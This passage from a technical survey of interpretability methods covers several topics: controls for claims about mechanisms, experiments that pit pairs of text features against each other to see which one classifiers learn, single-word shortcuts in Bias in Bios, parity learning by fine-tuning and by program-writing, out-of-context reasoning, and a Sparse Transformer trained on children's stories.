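Some researchers reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it helps people predict and control a model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* treats this position as reasonable if researchers state their goal. The position works less well if the goal is to predict behaviour on new kinds of input, because two explanations that agree on every tested intervention may lead to different predictions for those inputs.

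Another response is to adopt stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the whole network and justify leaving any part out. Preferring the simplest circuit is not enough, since this did not narrow the explanations to one in the XOR experiments. Claims about where a model represents each variable also need their own evidence. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a model and an algorithm can agree under corresponding interventions without this establishing those locations.

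A search that allows non-linear maps may be flexible enough to find a mechanism that isn't there. The simplest defence is to allow only linear maps. In the experiment with names, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, so they distinguished it from a random one. One reason for the restriction, given in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), is that later parts of a system can easily use linearly readable information. The paper found no known case of a pretrained language model using a variable stored non-linearly, but small recurrent networks do store information this way, so a linear search could miss a real mechanism.

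Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows only that a suitable map exists, and that such a map may be extremely overfitted. The proof doesn't guarantee that researchers can learn the map from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. But the maps in their experiments worked on held-out test examples, so testing on similar new inputs doesn't solve the problem by itself.

### A checklist for interpretability claims

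Four controls catch most of these errors:

1. Run the complete method on untrained models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing the real score with scores from many randomised networks. If training made no difference, a trained network would still beat five untrained ones one time in six by chance, and 19 untrained ones one time in 20. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, also compares each network with networks trained on other equations.
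2. Shuffle the latents, but preserve their structure. In the physics networks, scrambling a smooth quantity across points in space and time made it jagged, so every real quantity easily beat its shuffled version. For a Markov chain, exchanging whole state sequences between inputs would be a fairer test than shuffling individual states, because it preserves the transitions.
3. Hold out interventions as well as inputs. Fit the clusters, directions or alignment map on some combinations of latent values, then predict the exact output for combinations that played no part in the fitting. Insert wrong values too, as in the Markov experiment, and repeat the test on an untrained model.
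4. Test a rival latent that could explain the same result. For the Markov chain, the obvious rival is the latest symbol. The researcher could swap activations between positions that share this symbol but differ in their recovered state, then between positions that share the state but differ in the symbol. If only the second swap changes the prediction, the model is using the symbol.

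## Applying the tests to pretrained models and ordinary text

An experimenter can train a new network on one feature at a time to find out how hard each is to learn. But a pretrained language model already represents many features, and nobody knows beforehand how available each one is. Ordinary text also contains cues that nobody has listed. For example, Paduraru et al., in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, found shortcuts in medical notes on chest X-rays that cause dangerous false negatives.

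Experimenters can regain some control by planting a cue in existing text. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) added two artificial shortcuts to a dataset of film-review sentences. Experimenters then know the spurious feature they planted, but not the other cues in the sentences.

### A conflict test with real text

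In 2026, researchers applied the conflict design to pairs of ordinary text features. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a language model to tell Spanish code from English prose, so the language and the presence of code both predicted every label. They then tested it on Spanish prose and English code, where the two features predict different labels. The model mostly classified these passages by language.

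The researchers used 37 features, including tone, sentence length and whether a passage contains lies. Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 allowed all four combinations of the two features. They trained on each of these pairs in both directions, such as Spanish code against English prose and English code against Spanish prose, for a total of 1,326 experiments. One AI model wrote the passages and another checked the labels. Both classes covered the same topics.

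The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and three kinds of classifier. The first was the whole model, fine-tuned to answer X or Y. The other two were linear probes, one on the activations averaged over the passage and one on the activations at the last token before the answer.

The researchers measured preferences in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two labels. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% probability for each label, and log-odds of 5 mean a 99.3% probability for one of them. For each pair, they averaged the log-odds in favour of one feature across the two conflict groups.

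This average can't distinguish a balanced preference from a classifier that uses neither feature. A model that always answers X averages 0, because X is the language answer for Spanish prose and the code answer for English code. In about 40% of fine-tuning runs with closely matched features, the model did give nearly every passage the same label. Clear wins are easier to interpret. They were typically 5 to 20 points, while the median difference between the two conflict groups was only 1.3.

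The results fit a model in which each feature has a single strength, and the difference between two features' strengths predicts the outcome for that pair. If language beats code by 4 points and code beats lying by 3, language should beat lying by 7. When each pair was left out in turn, strengths estimated from the remaining pairs predicted its winner 92.4% of the time for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probing.

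Language and the replacement of letters with digits, as in "h3ll0", were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. A lie detector could therefore easily learn some other property that lies happen to share in its training data. In one experiment, emotional tone and truthfulness predicted the same label in training. Given an unemotional passage in which every sentence was false, the model assigned a probability of about 99.6% to the label for unemotional text.

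### Why probes and fine-tuned models differ

For the probe on averaged activations, a feature's strength depends mainly on how far the feature shifts the activations. Suppose one feature shifts them by a vector **a** in one class and −**a** in the other, and a second feature does the same with **b**. In training, the classes are centred on **a** + **b** and −**a** − **b**, so a simple probe measures how far a passage lies in the direction **a** + **b**. A conflict passage lies at **a** − **b**, and its score is

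(**a** + **b**) · (**a** − **b**) = |**a**|² − |**b**|²

If the shifts have lengths 3 and 1, the score is 9 − 1 = 8 in favour of the first feature. The probe's prediction therefore matches whichever feature shifts the activations further. The calculation is exact for a probe that picks the class with the nearer average and approximate for the probes in the experiment.

Fine-tuning produced a different ranking from the probe, with a rank correlation of 0.63 between the two. Planted marks, such as a random string that appears once, affected fine-tuning much more than expected from the averaged activations. This may be because attention can pick out a single token, whereas averaging over the passage dilutes it. A feature's availability therefore depends on the training method as well as the model. Each method's ranking was similar across four other models, with correlations of at least 0.98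 for the probe and 0.82 for fine-tuning.

Fine-tuned models were also easier to steer than the averaged probe. Naming the weaker feature in the prompt usually moved the models towards it but hardly affected the probe. Making the weaker feature more intense moved the models by 3.7 points on average and the probe by 0.22. The added intensity reversed 58% of the near-ties in fine-tuning but only one of the 663 probe results.

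Changing the training objective mattered less. Preference tuning, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, selected the same features as ordinary fine-tuning when one feature was clearly stronger. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* varied how common the spurious correlation was and found differences between the methods. Preference-based methods were relatively robust in mathematical reasoning, while ordinary fine-tuning did better on complex tasks that depend heavily on context.

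The single-strength model has exceptions. The language model learned mood when the training classes were confident, happy text and hedged, sad text, but it learned confidence when they were confident, sad text and hedged, happy text. The researchers couldn't explain why the direction of the pairing matters only in some cases.

They also tried adding one conflict group to the training data, such as Spanish prose labelled as prose. This gave the intended result on the remaining group in 69% of pairs, but it consistently failed when the stronger feature's advantage exceeded about 12.7 points. Such a failure doesn't prove that the model relies on language alone, because the three training groups also fit the rule "Spanish and code", which gives the wrong answer for English code. Adding examples from both conflict groups rules out that explanation. When the researchers did so, the result depended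 on the number of conflict examples rather than their share of the training data.

These results need replication. AI tools ran many of the experiments, and the researchers did not review the code in detail. The researcher who wrote up the results was about 80% confident in the overall account but thought at least one conclusion was probably wrong. Length, topic and layout predicted the winning feature no more than 53% of the time, so those cues are unlikely to explain the results. Other cues in the AI-written passages could still have influenced them.

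### Bias in Bios and single-word cues

Real text can make a method look more capable than it is if the task is easier than intended. SHIFT is a method for removing unwanted features from a classifier. A person inspects the sparse-autoencoder features that most affect the classifier and removes the irrelevant ones. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies.

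A linear probe on a small language model's activations learned to tell nurses from professors using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. It scored 63% on balanced data, compared with 93% for a probe trained on balanced data. Applying SHIFT and retraining raised its score to 93%. This looked like evidence that sparse autoencoders can remove a concept such as gender from a classifier.

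Later experiments showed that cues from single words could explain most of the improvement:

| Change | Accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all 55 selected features | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Remove only the 10 from the embedding layer | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Remove only the other 45 | 84.0% | 58.5% |
| Delete gendered words and train a new probe | 93.7% | 89.2% |

The ten features at the embedding layer can only represent individual tokens, because attention has not yet combined any words. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr." from the biographies worked best, although the new probe used an earlier layer than the original probe. At the original probe's layer, this method scored 86.5%.

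Profession was easy to identify from individual words too. A probe on another language model's averaged word embeddings, using none of the model's layers, scored 92.7% after the gendered words were deleted. Success on Bias in Bios therefore doesn't show whether SHIFT can remove a concept that depends on how words combine. Parity datasets avoid this problem because no single bit predicts the label. With natural text, experimenters can check for it by deleting the obvious words before trying anything more complicated.

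### Parity from examples and from programs

A pretrained model's performance on parity depends largely on what it is asked to produce. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 labelled 100-bit strings. The label was the parity of all the bits, or of the bits at three or ten hidden positions.

There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten positions out of 100, so identifying the right set takes at least 44 examples. The 200 examples therefore contain more than enough information. The table compares fine-tuning three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters to several ways of using GPT-5-Thinking, a much larger model from 2025.

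| Method | All 100 bits | Three hidden bits | Ten hidden bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, best small model | 51.2% | 51.0% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 predicts labels, no tools | 82% | 47% | 47% |
| GPT-5 predicts labels, with tools | 99% | 75% | 79% |
| GPT-5 writes programs, no tools | 100% | 50.1% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5 writes programs, with tools | 100% | 100% | 100% |

To predict labels, GPT-5 received the 200 examples in its prompt and classified new strings directly. In the program-writing method, it received 100 of them and proposed up to five Python programs. The researchers ran the programs on the other 100 examples and kept the most accurate one. They never updated the model's weights.

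Gradient training still failed with more examples. A small transformer trained from scratch on 100,000 examples of the ten-bit parity task reached 100% accuracy on its training set but only 50.7% on new strings. Fine-tuned models also stayed near chance on this task.

Singhal and colleagues proved a lower bound for a simplified form of gradient training, but it doesn't fully explain these failures. Ignoring constants, the number of examples needed is at least √N/2ᵇ, where N is the number of possible parities and b is the number of bits used to store each gradient value. For the ten-bit parity, √N is about 4.2 million, so the bound is about 16,000 examples with 8-bit values and 63 with 16-bit values. Training failed with 100,000 examples, far more than either bound.

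Intermediate information makes the task easier for gradient training, as in the earlier experiments with written steps. By the reasoning in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), learning a three-bit parity over 100 positions takes on the order of 10,000 examples. Revealing one of the three bits leaves a two-bit parity, which takes on the order of 100 examples.

Parity is therefore hard to learn from examples by gradient descent, but easy for a model that can write and run code. Without tools, GPT-5 found the full parity, a familiar rule that can be written without knowing any positions, but not parity over hidden positions. With tools, it also found parity over hidden positions, which it could do by solving the examples as linear equations, for instance by Gaussian elimination.

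Tools alone were not enough, since two general systems that used GPT-5 to carry out machine-learning projects could also run code but scored at most 54% on these parities. The programming method works when the model is reasonably likely to propose the right program. If each proposal has a 50% chance of being right, five proposals include a correct one 97% of the time. When the label depended on the output of SHA-256, a cryptographic function, the method scored only 50.1%.

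If parity is meant to be the hard feature in a test of a pretrained model, the experimenter has to control whether the model can run code or write out steps. When a model solves the task by running a program, its success is also weak evidence about which features the network would use if it had to answer directly.

### Inferring hidden bits from scattered documents

A model can also learn hidden values from training documents and then output them when prompted. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this with eight variables that had random names such as HKDHS. Four were set to 1 and four to 0. Each training document was a short Python program that computed the parity of four to six variables, followed by the answer. No document gave a variable's value directly.

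After fine-tuning on 32,000 of these documents, GPT-3.5 assigned an average probability of about 80% to the correct value of a variable. It could also use the values in other tasks, such as choosing between two words depending on whether a variable was 1. GPT-4 did better, and Llama 3 models also beat the baseline. When GPT-3.5 instead received up to 200 documents in its prompt, it could not even solve new examples of the original task.

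This problem was much smaller than the hidden-position problem on which fine-tuning failed, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The answer to each program is the parity of the variables that equal 1, so the model had to identify four variables out of eight. That gives 70 possible sets, compared with 17 trillion for ten positions out of 100.

Repeated variables made the task easier still. In A + A + B + B + C, the repeats cancel and the answer is the value of C. If variables are drawn at random, this happens in about 18% of the five-variable programs. The result still shows that a model can use a learned value in a new format, but it is weak evidence that fine-tuning can solve large parity problems.

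*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) calls this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning, and later studies extended it from facts to behaviour. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), models fine-tuned to choose risky options could describe themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that training a model to use 19th-century bird names made it act more generally as if it were from that century. The training data fitted both a narrow rule about birds and a broader one about the period, so questions on other topics served as a conflict set.

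### Whether artificial structure resembles language

Experiments on artificial data are more informative about language models if both kinds of data lead to similar internal mechanisms. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, tested this for three mechanisms found in language models:

- Induction heads complete repeated patterns, as in the circuit that Fittschen and colleagues copied between models.
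- Function vectors carry information about a task from one context and help the model when researchers insert them into another.
- The Hydra effect is the tendency of later parts of a network to compensate when researchers remove an earlier part.

Small transformers were trained on sequences divided into segments. In the hierarchical version, a global latent feature influenced a local one in each segment, roughly as a document's topic influences its paragraphs. The last token in each segment depended on both features, so earlier segments helped predict it. The flat version kept the segments and the surface statistics but removed the global feature.

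Induction heads, function vectors and the Hydra effect for single attention heads appeared with hierarchical data and were nearly absent with flat data. The differences ranged from 1.8 to 4.5 standard deviations. When the researchers removed whole layers instead of single heads, the difference in the Hydra effect was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

They then compared OLMo-1B, a model trained on natural text, with two models trained on larger artificial datasets. The one trained on a hierarchical grammar developed induction heads after about 6,000 steps, much as OLMo did, and had a stronger Hydra effect. The other, trained on data in which each token depended only on the previous few, developed neither induction heads nor a Hydra effect. The researchers did not measure function vectors in OLMo because of the cost.

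This is good evidence that artificial data can reproduce some mechanisms found in language models. Rohweder and colleagues also call hierarchy absolutely necessary, but their experiment doesn't establish that. In the flat data, earlier segments contained no useful information about later ones, so retrieving anything from them wouldn't have improved a network's predictions. A better control would be non-hierarchical data in which distant tokens still help with prediction, such as repeated random strings. Hierarchy may not be sufficient either, since the crossing brackets that Fittschen and colleagues used produced no induction circuit.

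The Hydra effect also complicates tests that remove part of a network. If another part compensates, the output can stay the same even though the model normally uses the removed part.

### A language model with known units

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, argue that it is unclear whether findings from toy tasks apply to real models, because toy tasks don't involve natural language. They therefore trained a small language model on children's stories and designed it so that its internal units would be easier to identify.

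The model has five layers, each with 8,192 neurons in its multi-layer perceptron, but only the eight most active neurons in a layer contribute at each position. This encourages each neuron to specialise. To test whether people could interpret the neurons, the researchers had another language model describe a neuron from the text that activated it most, then use the description to predict when it would be active. The predictions were 86.6% accurate, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary transformer with the same loss. Chance accuracy was 50%.

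Small groups of neurons were often enough to reproduce a prediction. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 98%. Keeping only 11 neurons preserved 95% of that probability, and removing those 11 left about 20% of it. In 14 of 15 other examples, 50 neurons or fewer preserved at least 95% of the original probability, with a median of 12 neurons.

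Each layer's output is a sum of eight known vectors, so the researchers could test whether interpretability methods recovered them. A sparse autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct the output, found vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.465 to the true ones. A transcoder, which learns to predict the output from the layer's input, reached 0.709, which is still only approximate recovery. The transcoder may have benefited from having nearly the same structure as the layer, but it also scored higher when the researchers changed how many units could be active.

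They also trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each of its neurons drew most of its activity from about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons, many of them unrelated. This supports the idea that neurons in ordinary models are hard to interpret because they combine many features.

The Sparse Transformer is still far from a typical language model. It was trained on simple stories, and Korznikov and colleagues say it is too small to represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world. The units inside the network are known, but the hidden variables behind its training data are not fully known, as they would be in a latent-feature task, because nobody has a complete list of them for a children's story. The artificial tasks inserted into OLMo's training text had known latent features, but OLMo's internal units were not known in advance. Researchers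 could study known features and known units together by inserting a parity task into the stories used to train a Sparse Transformer.
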